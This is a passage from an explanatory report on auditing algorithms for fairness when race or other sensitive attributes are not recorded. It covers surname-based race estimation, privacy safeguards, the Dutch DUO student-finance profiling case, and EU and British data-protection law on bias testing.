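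Membership is harder to estimate for groups with few distinctive surnames or neighbourhoods. In the health records that *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines, BIFSG had an AUC of 0.936 for identifying Hispanic patients but 0.675 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

### Why the likeliest group can exaggerate a gap

An audit can go wrong even if every estimated probability of group membership is correct. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show this in *Fairness Under Unawareness* with two invented neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. Group 1 makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood and 30% of the low-income one.

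Suppose a lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other neighbourhood. 70% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2 live in the high-income neighbourhood, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only addresses assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to Group 1 and everyone else to Group 2, and finds a gap of 100 points. The estimate is too high because the auditor has counted the approved members of Group 2 as Group 1 and the rejected members of Group 1 as Group 2.

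A second lender favours Group 2 slightly within each neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Low-income | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

Overall, this lender approves 55% of Group 1 and 45% of Group 2, a gap of 10 points. The auditor finds approval rates of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points.

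### Weighting by probability

Chen and colleagues propose counting people in fractions instead. Each resident of the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of Group 1 and 0.3 of a member of Group 2. For the first lender, this gives the correct gap of 40 points. For the second, it gives rates of 59.2% and 40.8%. That gap of 18.4 points is still too large, but much closer to the true gap of 10 points.

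The remaining error depends on a covariance. Let Z be the proxies, here the neighbourhood, and let 1(A = g) equal 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. In a large sample,

estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A = g), Ŷ | Z)]/P(A = g)

The covariance is positive when the lender approves the group's members more often than other people with the same proxies. E averages the covariance over the population. For the second lender, the covariance for Group 1 is −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Group 1 is half the population, so its estimated approval rate is too high by 0.021/0.5, or 4.2 percentage points. Group 2's is 4.2 points too low, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too large.

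If the lender instead treats members of Group 2 worse than their neighbours of other races, the signs reverse and weighting understates the gap. Weighting in effect assumes that neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval, which is a serious weakness because unequal treatment of neighbours is one of the things an auditor most wants to detect.

The error disappears if the covariance is zero. This happens with an unaware model if the auditor estimates race from all of the model's inputs, because those inputs completely determine the decision. But the census doesn't publish the racial make-up of every combination of income, savings and debts, so the auditor would need other data that record race alongside the same inputs. This also works only for selection rates, because error rates depend on who repays, which may still differ by race among people with the same inputs.

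### A test on 17 million mortgage applications

Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, so Chen and colleagues could compare estimated gaps with real ones in about 17 million American applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers estimated race from census tract alone, a weaker method than BISG.

The first method assigned a race only to applicants whose probability of belonging to one group exceeded a threshold. This underestimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but was accurate for white applicants, so it exaggerated the gaps between them. A stricter threshold exaggerated the gaps more. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who still had a label lived in the most segregated tracts, which tended to have lower incomes and approval rates.

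Weighting, by contrast, understated the gaps. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants from the same tract, so the covariance had the sign that makes the estimated gap too small. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the weighted estimate was only slightly too low, while the threshold estimate could be too high or too low.

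### When labels hide a gap

Assigning people to their most likely group can also make the estimated gap between groups smaller than the true one, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, prove that this happens within a single place if names are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race. The estimated gap is then the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of two error rates. If 20% of the people labelled Black are white and 10% of those labelled white are Black, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 20 × (1 − 0.3), or 14 points.

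This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' results, which compare people across places. Putting people in the wrong group shrinks the measured gap, but labels that follow rich and poor neighbourhoods can enlarge it. The net effect depends on the data. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG errors reduced the measured racial gaps in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) reports a test that predicted race from last names, in which the estimated disparity was 0.02 and the true one was above 0.10.

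Xin and colleagues found that estimated race overstated the difference in car insurance premiums between Black and white voters but understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters. They matched North Carolina voters with typical premiums for their zip code, age and gender. Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters' when grouped by reported race, and $3.42 more when grouped by BIFSG labels. With BIFSG labels, the difference fell from $3.55 to $3.32 for Hispanic voters and from $2.04 to $1.77 for Asian voters. These are average premiums for a standard driver, not what the voters paid, so the test is better evidence about the method than about insurers.

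*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) points out that a model trained to predict group membership with as few errors as possible can still produce a substantially biased fairness audit.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more promising correction called BIRDiE, which uses differences in outcomes between people who live in the same place but have different surnames. In a test on party registration in North Carolina, it cut the error in estimated racial differences by up to 84%. However, it assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race and place. This assumption fails if a recruiter reacts to the surname itself. It can also fail because of marriage, since women who take the surname of a husband of another race differ politically from other women of their own race. Dasanaike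 found that, as a result, BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters.

### Reporting a range instead of one figure

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) recommend that auditors report every gap between groups that is consistent with the data. An auditor typically has one dataset with decisions and proxies, and another, such as the census, with race and proxies. Neither dataset records both a person's race and the decision about that person, and more data of the same kind would not solve this.

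The two datasets do limit how many members of Group 1 the lender could have approved. If a share p of a neighbourhood's residents belongs to Group 1 and the lender approves a share q of all residents, the approved members of Group 1 make up between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q) of its residents.

In the second lender's high-income neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 applicants belong to Group 1 and the lender approves 73 applicants, so it must have approved between 43 and 70 members of Group 1. In the low-income neighbourhood, 30 applicants belong to Group 1 and the lender approves 27 applicants, so it approved between 0 and 27 members of Group 1. Overall, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of Group 1's 100 applicants, and the rest of its 100 approvals went to Group 2. The gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of Group 2 to 94 points in favour of Group 1.

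Better proxies narrow the range of possible gaps. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, with the same overall approval rates, the gap would be between 36 and 56 points. The range also narrows when the proxies predict the decision. For the first lender, who decides by neighbourhood alone, the gap is exactly 40 points.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and also contained zero. Adding income to county barely helped. These proxies are weaker than the surname and census tract used in BISG, so BISG could give narrower ranges.

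The method was more useful in a study of 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, because the proxies included genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the ranges showed that a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The ranges could not show whether the algorithm did better for white or Black patients.

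Asking even a few people can help. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) tests a method that combines race probabilities for 150,000 people with the actual race of 1,500 of them. The method uses the small sample to check the covariances that determine whether the estimates are too high or too low, then uses the full data to set upper and lower limits on the gap between groups.

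### Training for fairness without group labels

Other researchers have tried to make models fairer without estimating anyone's group. Suppose one model makes errors for 5% of 900 people and 35% of another 100, while a second model makes errors for 9% of each group. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it would select the first model, whose average is 8%. Training that minimizes error in the worst-off part of the data would select the second.

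*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) applied this idea to services that people can abandon. If a service works badly for a minority, its members leave, later training data include fewer of them, and the service gets worse for those who remain. The paper's training method gives more weight to the cases with the largest errors, regardless of group. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) added a second model that learns which combinations of inputs and labels tend to have large errors and gives those cases more weight. This improved the AUC for the worst-served protected groups in several datasets.

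*Proxy Fairness* (2018) instead suggested equalising results between substitute groups, such as college applicants with different last names, in the hope that this would also help the real groups.

Researchers have since produced dozens of variations, which Wang and colleagues review in a 2025 survey. Some methods collect the attribute from part of the population and predict it for the rest, taking into account how certain each prediction is. Wang and colleagues also identify problems with the basic ideas. The worst-off cases may be outliers or people the model misclassified, rather than members of a disadvantaged community. Weak proxies can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) considers an auditor who knows how often estimates of group membership are wrong, but not for whom. Such an auditor still can't accurately identify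 the members of a combined group, such as white women over 40.

None of these methods can show that a finished model treats groups equally. Lahoti and colleagues could report gains for protected groups only because their test data recorded group membership. Higher accuracy for the worst-off cases doesn't imply equal approval rates. And because these methods measure errors against the recorded labels, they can't correct a biased label, such as the use of cost as a measure of illness in the health-care algorithm.

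### Labelling people without asking them

Someone who leaves a question about race blank may have done so deliberately, and an auditor who estimates the answer overrides that choice. The estimate may also be wrong, as when BIFSG counts an Asian woman as white because she took her husband's surname. Asking people lets them describe themselves, though a form may still offer categories that don't fit.

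The objection becomes stronger as estimation spreads to more groups and countries. Chasalow and colleagues estimate religious sect in Lebanon using lists of typical names, which a language model can write, instead of census tables. They aim to measure disparities, but the same technique could help someone find members of a religious minority.

Defenders reply that auditors need only totals. In a weighted audit, they don't have to assign each person to a group, and errors about individuals can partly cancel out. Chasalow and colleagues overestimated the white share of Florida's electorate by 5.8 percentage points when they assigned each voter to the most likely group, but underestimated it by 1.4 points when they averaged the probabilities instead.

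*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, a family of methods for estimating how common a group is in a set of people. An auditor who estimates that Group 2 accounts for 40 of a lender's 120 approvals and 60 of its 80 refusals can estimate the group's approval rate at 40% without knowing which applicants belong to it.

The reply is persuasive about how auditors should use estimates, but it doesn't remove the objection. BISG still calculates a probability for each person before anyone computes totals, and a 98% probability is close to a label. An organisation that keeps these probabilities could later use them to target individuals, and the law may treat them as sensitive data. Totals can also be wrong when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently.

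## What are the dangers of collecting sensitive data, and can safeguards answer them?

Governments, employers and thieves can use records of people's race or religion against them. Asking for this information can also drive people away or make a harmful system look respectable. Technical safeguards can greatly reduce the risk that anyone learns an individual's answer. They do little to fix badly chosen categories, and they can't show whether an organisation should be running the system it audits.

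Most tools for measuring unfairness need sensitive data. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists six free toolkits, including ones from Microsoft, IBM, Google and LinkedIn, all of which require it.

### Reuse for another purpose

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, head of the Dutch Central Bureau of Statistics, reported rapid progress on a population register that would follow each resident "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local administration and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that by early 1941, under German occupation, the head of the registration office, J. L. Lentz, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jewish and Roma residents. These registers and the related identity cards helped the authorities find people to deport.

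Amsterdam's registry already recorded residents' religion when the German occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register in January 1941. Officials then checked the forms against the registry and marked Jewish residents' cards with a "J", as Tammes (2017) explains in *Surviving the Holocaust*. Historians believe that nearly everyone complied with the order, partly because the authorities already commonly recorded people's religion.

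About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The register can't explain the whole difference, because the countries differed in other ways, such as how the Germans governed them. Seltzer and Anderson point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. Another possible reason, according to Tammes, is that German Jews received more temporary exemptions from deportation.

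US law protected the confidentiality of answers to the 1940 census. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that Congress suspended that protection in March 1942, after the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the change. The bureau then supplied block-by-block figures showing where Japanese Americans lived, to help round them up for internment. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* adds that in August 1943 the Treasury asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and received them within seven days. Congress restored confidentiality in 1947.

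The block-by-block figures contained no names, but they were what Seltzer and Anderson call "mesodata", totals for areas small enough to guide officers on the ground. Releasing only totals is therefore not always safe.

Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, told Scientific American that the bureau now protects confidentiality far better than it used to, and that credit card companies and electronic tollbooths hold more useful data for surveillance. Immigration enforcement partly supports his second point. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) notes that the American immigration agency ICE bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. One more column in a lender's records may add little to what agencies can already buy. But the purchase also shows that agencies seek out commercial data, and a lender's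 promise of secrecy protects people only as far as the law backs it.

Reuse can also happen without hostile intent. In 2019 the United States government developed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, to guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons received orders to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, a purpose it wasn't designed for.

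An organisation can prevent later reuse by deleting individual records after an audit, but it then can't repeat the audit or compensate the people it harmed. American transplant hospitals, for example, used individual records to correct Black patients' waiting times.

### Leaks and small groups

A breach can expose everyone in a file, but an organisation can also reveal private information about one person by publishing totals. Suppose an office reports three disabled employees in May and four in June, and only one person joined in between. Colleagues can work out that the newcomer is disabled. Similarly, if an employer reports that it refused promotion to all five Muslim applicants, anyone who knows that a colleague is Muslim and applied can tell that the colleague was refused.

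Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because a combination of age, job and postcode may fit only one person. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that marginalised people can remain vulnerable to re-identification. A common remedy is k-anonymity, which merges categories until at least k people share each combination of recorded facts. For example, an employer might replace exact ages with ten-year bands. Data about people with rare combinations need the most merging, so they become the least precise.

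### Categories that don't fit

Most forms offer a short list of groups. Andrus and Villeneuve note that many forms leave out non-binary people, for example. They also mention efforts to count Pacific Islanders separately from Asian Americans, because a combined category can hide disadvantaged subgroups.

A form can also record the wrong aspect of identity. If a man describes himself as white but recruiters usually see him as Black, an audit based on his own answer will count his rejection as a white applicant's. Official categories change too. Jaime and Kern (2024) note that the American census has traditionally treated race and ethnicity separately but plans a combined question for 2030.

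Some critics also worry that sorting people by race makes race look like a natural fact. Researchers who find worse health among Black patients may attribute it to biology when the cause is how society treats them. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning researchers rely on rigid American racial categories that erase mixed-race people and make little sense in Europe. They recommend replacing race categories with measures of the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, spoken language or nationality. People from the affected communities would help to choose these traits. Höltgen and Oliver, who both worked on *Position*, also ran the experiments in which leaving out an attribute narrowed selection-rate gaps.

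Recording specific traits such as skin tone and nationality could make audits more precise, since a recruiter who dislikes an accent may not care about ancestry. But these traits are sensitive too, so the risks of reuse and leaks remain. Measuring more traits also divides applicants into smaller groups, which makes gaps between them harder to detect.

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) describe a dilemma for designers, because using racial categories can reinforce them but ignoring them can leave racial inequality unmeasured. They suggest deriving race-like groups automatically from patterns of segregation. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) replies that it would be "a grave error" to replace existing racial categories with inferred ones, because race, though socially constructed, still has power. An auditor checking whether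 a landlord turns away people he sees as Black needs to know which applicants he sees that way.

### People who refuse to answer

People who fear misuse of their data may decline to give it. This skews an audit if the people who answer have different outcomes from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2, and everyone in Group 1 states their race. In Group 2, 60% of approved applicants state theirs, but only 40% of refused applicants do. For every 100 applicants in Group 2, the lender then has answers from 30 it approved and 20 it refused. Group 2's approval rate appears to be 60%, the same as Group 1's, so the audit doesn't show the real gap of 10 percentage points.

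*Statistical Challenges in Analyzing Migrant Backgrounds Among University Students* (2025) compared a voluntary online survey at an Italian university with the university's full records and found a significant bias of this kind. The comparison covered only a few variables.

Distrust can be reasonable, and it can grow quickly. Andrus and Villeneuve report that far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. A lender can reduce distrust by explaining what the data are for and asking only after it has made its decision. It still needs to check whether people who answer were approved at the same rate as people who don't, which it can do without knowing anyone's race.

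### Audits that make a harmful system look fair

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that the greatest harm from some systems comes from using them at all. For such systems, collecting demographic data can do more harm than good, because it draws attention to biases that look fixable. Suppose a city makes unjustified home visits to 10% of welfare claimants in every demographic group. An audit would find no difference between the groups' visit rates, and the city could present the visits as fair.

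Critics also object that a company that holds the data can decide what counts as fairness. It may choose a measure on which it does well, or adjust its model without improving anything for the people it affects. Insurers, for example, popularised "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk, which can justify charging some groups more.

But a harmful system can also last for years without demographic data. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way before the discrimination became known.

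### A third party that holds the attribute

*Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposes, among other approaches, that a trusted third party store the data needed for an audit. For example, loan applicants could tell the third party their race, and the lender could send it a list of decisions. The third party would match the two using code numbers and return only the approval rates for each race, so the lender would never see any applicant's race.

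The audit of DUO worked in a similar way, with the national statistics office as the third party. DUO's profile used only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff then used the scores and other information to choose whom to investigate.

According to Algorithm Audit, the foundation that examined DUO's checks, journalists reported in 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers were defending against DUO had a migration background. This was a strong warning, but it didn't show how often DUO investigated students from each group. DUO therefore asked the statistics office for figures on students' origins at each stage. The office provided only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people.

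Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to compare students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin. The table gives the results for 2014, when the data covered about 249,000 students.

| Outcome | Rate for non-European background, relative to Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Profile labelled the student high risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
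| Staff selected the student, among those labelled high risk | 5.5 times |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled low risk | 1.8 times |
| Home visit found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The totals showed that the selection by staff added to the profile's bias, but not why. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and noted that the working instructions could be the cause, for instance because they excluded student housing from visits. The data also could not show whether one group misused the grant more often, because DUO had randomly checked too few students.

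The categories also had limits. The statistics office counts a student as having a migration background only if the student or a parent was born abroad, so a student whose grandparents immigrated counts as Dutch, even if officials treat that student as foreign.

The government had apologised before these figures were released. In light of them, the education minister said the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. The government announced a €61 million compensation plan.

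*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the data on origins. The researchers used software to group 214,599 students by the three inputs and find groups that the profile treated differently. The profile had labelled 50% of one group high risk, compared with 19% and 3% of the other two. Students in the first group were more often in vocational education and living near their parents. Using the statistics office's totals, the researchers estimated that 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others. The software could show which students deserved a closer look, but the link to migration background came from the official figures.

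The statistics office already held the data, so nobody had to ask students anything new. A private lender would usually need a third party to collect it. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) points out that companies may not want to show the third party their models, and that applicants may fear hackers will steal their data from it. The third party must also stay trustworthy, as Americans expected the Census Bureau to when they answered the 1940 census.

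### Computing on answers that nobody can read

Kilbertus and colleagues designed an audit in which neither the lender nor the regulator can read anyone's race. They used secure multi-party computation, a method by which two parties calculate a result from secret inputs and learn only the result. To certify a model, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Each applicant codes their group as z, which is 0 or 1, and picks a random number r. The applicant's browser sends z − r to the lender and r to the regulator.
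2. Applicants send their other details to the regulator. The lender keeps its model secret.
3. The two computers jointly calculate whether the model meets a fairness rule, such as a minimum ratio between the groups' approval rates. The lender and the regulator learn only whether it passed.
4. The regulator receives a digital fingerprint of the approved model, which doesn't reveal how the model works. If a refused applicant complains later, the regulator can check whether the lender secretly switched to another model.

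A small example shows how the parties can count people they can't identify. The real system uses numbers up to 2⁶⁴, but this example uses only 0 to 99 and wraps around, so 1 − 37 = −36 becomes −36 + 100 = 64.

| Applicant | Group (z) | Regulator receives r | Lender receives z − r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| **Total (last two digits)** | **2** | **34** | **68** |

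The regulator and the lender each see a list of random numbers. Their totals add up to 102, which becomes 2, the number of applicants in the group coded 1. The real calculation is more complicated because it also hides the lender's model.

The researchers tested the method on five datasets of 512 to 65,536 people. Certifying a model took less than a second, and training a new one to meet the fairness rule took between 1 and 111 minutes on a laptop.

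The protection fails if the lender and the regulator combine their numbers, because they could then read everyone's answer. A government could pass a law ordering them to do this. The lender may also be able to infer race from its other inputs. Small groups caused difficulties here too. One dataset had seven sensitive attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. When the researchers required fairness on all seven, the model tended to give everyone a negative prediction.

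### Adding noise to the results

Encryption hides the answers but doesn't limit what the published results reveal. If an office released exact monthly totals, its employees could still identify the disabled newcomer, however securely it had calculated them. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise, so that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. For any person and any possible result,

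P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε · P(result without the person)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. For a count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε = 0.1, one person can change the probability of any result by about 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people.

Suppose a lender publishes the size of each group and a noisy count of its approvals, and really approved half of every group.

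| Group size | Actual approvals | Typical noise in the count | Typical error in the approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 14 people | 0.14 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 14 people | 1.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 50 | 14 people | 14 percentage points |

The noise is the same for every group because one person can change any count by at most one. It hardly matters in a group of 10,000 people, but in a group of 100 it could hide a large gap or create a false one. Setting ε to 1 would reduce the error for the smallest group to 1.4 percentage points, but one person's data could then make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. The loss of privacy also adds up across releases, so ten counts about the same people, each with ε = 0.1, give a total ε of 1.

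### Keeping the data apart from decisions

A simpler safeguard is to make questions about sensitive attributes voluntary and store the answers where the people and software making decisions can't read them. Andrus and Villeneuve think self-identification gives people the most control and is probably the most accurate method, but it often leaves many blanks. Separate storage prevents a loan officer from using the answers, but the organisation can still match them to names, so a hacker could steal them or a court could order their release.

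Airbnb took a different approach in Project Lighthouse, created in 2020 to measure discrimination against guests. It used guests' first names and profile photos, rather than their own answers, to record how others would probably perceive their race, as Fortune (2022) explains. This suits the problem because hosts who discriminate also react to the race they perceive. It also avoids gaps in the data from guests who don't answer, but it gives guests less say in how the company describes them.

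In a sample of 750,000 Airbnb reservation requests from 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) reports that by 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.4. Airbnb had changed several features in response to the findings. The figures can't show how much each change contributed, or whether the gap would have narrowed anyway.

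Airbnb also used the data to test a form of unawareness. It had earlier stopped showing hosts a guest's photo until they accepted the booking. Airbnb found that this slightly reduced the gap between guests perceived as Black and white but did not remove it.

Airbnb itself chose to measure the booking rate, which covers only guests it considers eligible. The rate can't show discrimination in deciding who is eligible, and it leaves out people who gave up before trying to book.

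### What the safeguards leave unsolved

The table shows how far each safeguard reduces each danger.

| Safeguard | Reuse | Leaks | Poor categories | Refusal | Making a harmful system look fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Partly, while the law protects it | Partly, but the third party can leak | No | Partly, if people trust it | No, unless it can also judge the system |
| Computation on split answers | Largely, unless the two holders cooperate | Largely | No | Partly, if people understand it | No |
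| Differential privacy | Only for published results | Largely, for published results | No, and it makes small categories harder to study | Little | No |
| Separate voluntary answers | Keeps them from decision-makers only | Little | Partly, if people can describe themselves | No, since people may decline | No |

Andrus and Villeneuve suggest that better control over the data could address more of these problems than secrecy alone. In a data cooperative, people pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the data. Members could choose the categories and say what an audit should measure. For instance, Indigenous tribes that ran their own data collection rejected outsiders' definitions of membership based on "blood quantum", the share of a person's ancestry that is Indigenous.

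Members of a cooperative could also refuse to help with an audit of a system they oppose. But Andrus and Villeneuve accept that companies are unlikely to work with cooperatives unless something outside the company forces them to. If the cooperative paid for data, poorer people might give up more privacy. Members' data can also reveal things about people who haven't joined.

Some systems may need to be replaced rather than audited. In 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop profiling citizens in public services and to check people at random or check everyone instead, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would also provide evidence on whether misuse differs between groups, which DUO lacked. If a profile could predict misuse, random checks would probably find fewer cases per visit than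 profiling would. DUO is nevertheless building a new detection system, and the education minister has promised an independent review before the agency uses it.

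## What do European and British law allow?

European Union law lets organisations collect data on ethnicity, religion or health to check an AI system for bias, but only if nothing less intrusive would work. This permission covered a narrow group of companies until July 2026, when it was extended to almost everyone who builds AI or uses it professionally. Britain has had a broader permission since 2018, while France restricts ethnic data more tightly.

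### Two bodies of law in conflict

EU directives prohibit discrimination based on age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination, roughly the European equivalent of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts people with one of these characteristics at a disadvantage.

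European car insurers may not base a customer's price on gender, so their pricing models have to leave it out. Insurers may still charge careful drivers less. *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (Van Bekkum, 2026) argues that this seems justifiable even if women drive more carefully and pay less on average, because a man who drives carefully also gets the lower price.

To find out whether a neutral rule disadvantages an ethnic group, a lender has to know which applicants belong to that group. But Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing special category data unless an exception applies. These data cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetics, biometric identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A lender could therefore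 break discrimination law unknowingly, because collecting the data it needs to check may break data protection law. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) points out that the GDPR partly aims to prevent discrimination, so the conflict also exists within a single law.

Article 9 does not cover every attribute that an auditor might need.

| Attribute | Protected by the EU directives? | Special category data? |
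|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Income | No | No |

A lender can compare men with women, or richer applicants with poorer ones, without an exception to Article 9. It still needs a legal ground for using the data, must tell people what the data are for, and may not collect more than it needs. Amsterdam checked its welfare model by nationality and gender, which aren't on the Article 9 list, but it would have needed an exception to check by ethnicity.

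### Did the GDPR need a new exception?

A 2023 article by van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, reprinted as a chapter of van Bekkum's book, examines whether any existing exception allowed bias testing. One possible exception is explicit consent, but consent is valid only if people give it freely. A job applicant may fear that refusing to state their ethnicity will lose them the job, so an employer generally can't rely on their consent. The employer could ask rejected applicants after filling the post, but many might still refuse.

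The exception for legal claims covers only actual or imminent disputes, not routine checks. Two others, for substantial public interest and for statistics, apply only where the EU or a member state has passed a law that uses them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of only one member state that had passed such a law for this purpose, the United Kingdom, which had since left the EU.

They thought the best argument for a new exception was that companies, regulators and researchers could all test systems more easily. But they warned that the data could be leaked or reused, and that companies could use bias testing as a pretext for mass collection. They also noted that European courts treat storing sensitive data as an interference with privacy even if nobody looks at it. They found these arguments hard to weigh, and doubted that an exception was justified while auditing methods were still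 immature.

### Estimating ethnicity doesn't avoid the ban

Under rulings by the EU Court of Justice, an auditor who estimates ethnicity from names and addresses instead of asking for it is probably still subject to Article 9. In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian law that required the online publication of officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. It held that publishing the name amounted to processing special category data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that Article 9's ban applies even if the information is wrong or the company did not mean to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even when the customer needed no prescription.

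The probability that someone belongs to an ethnic group, calculated from their surname, is therefore likely to fall under Article 9 even if the inference is wrong. The Court has not settled how strong the link between data and ethnicity must be for the data to count as special category data. Surnames, postcodes and the languages on a CV can all indicate ethnicity, and if each counted, even an employer with an unaware model would need an exception to read applications.

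### The first exception and its gaps

The EU created an exception in 2024 in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, from a deployer, which uses one professionally. A company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, an employer that uses the tool is a deployer, and a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

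Article 10(5) applied only to providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. *It's complicated* (2025) describes the exception as an often overlooked case in which the Act gives providers rights as well as duties.

Van Bekkum (2025) identifies two main gaps in the exception in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. First, an employer that rented a hiring tool could not use the exception, even though bias may appear only when a tool built in, for example, Greece is used to sort applicants in the Netherlands. Second, providers could look for bias only in the data they used to train and test the system, not in the finished model or in how customers used it.

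The Dutch dating app Breeze recommended people based on the likes of similar users, which could disadvantage users from ethnic minorities. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said the company was allowed and required to correct this. But the exception in Article 10(5) covers only high-risk systems, and dating apps aren't high-risk, so it did not let the company process the ethnic data it needed.

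### How Article 4a replaced it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the Council of the EU, the proposal would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process special category data to detect and correct bias. It also lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

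The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that testing for bias could sometimes justify using such data, but asked legislators to keep the stricter standard and limit the wider permission to cases where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm. The European Parliament then proposed tighter conditions in line with the opinion, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports.

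The result was Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

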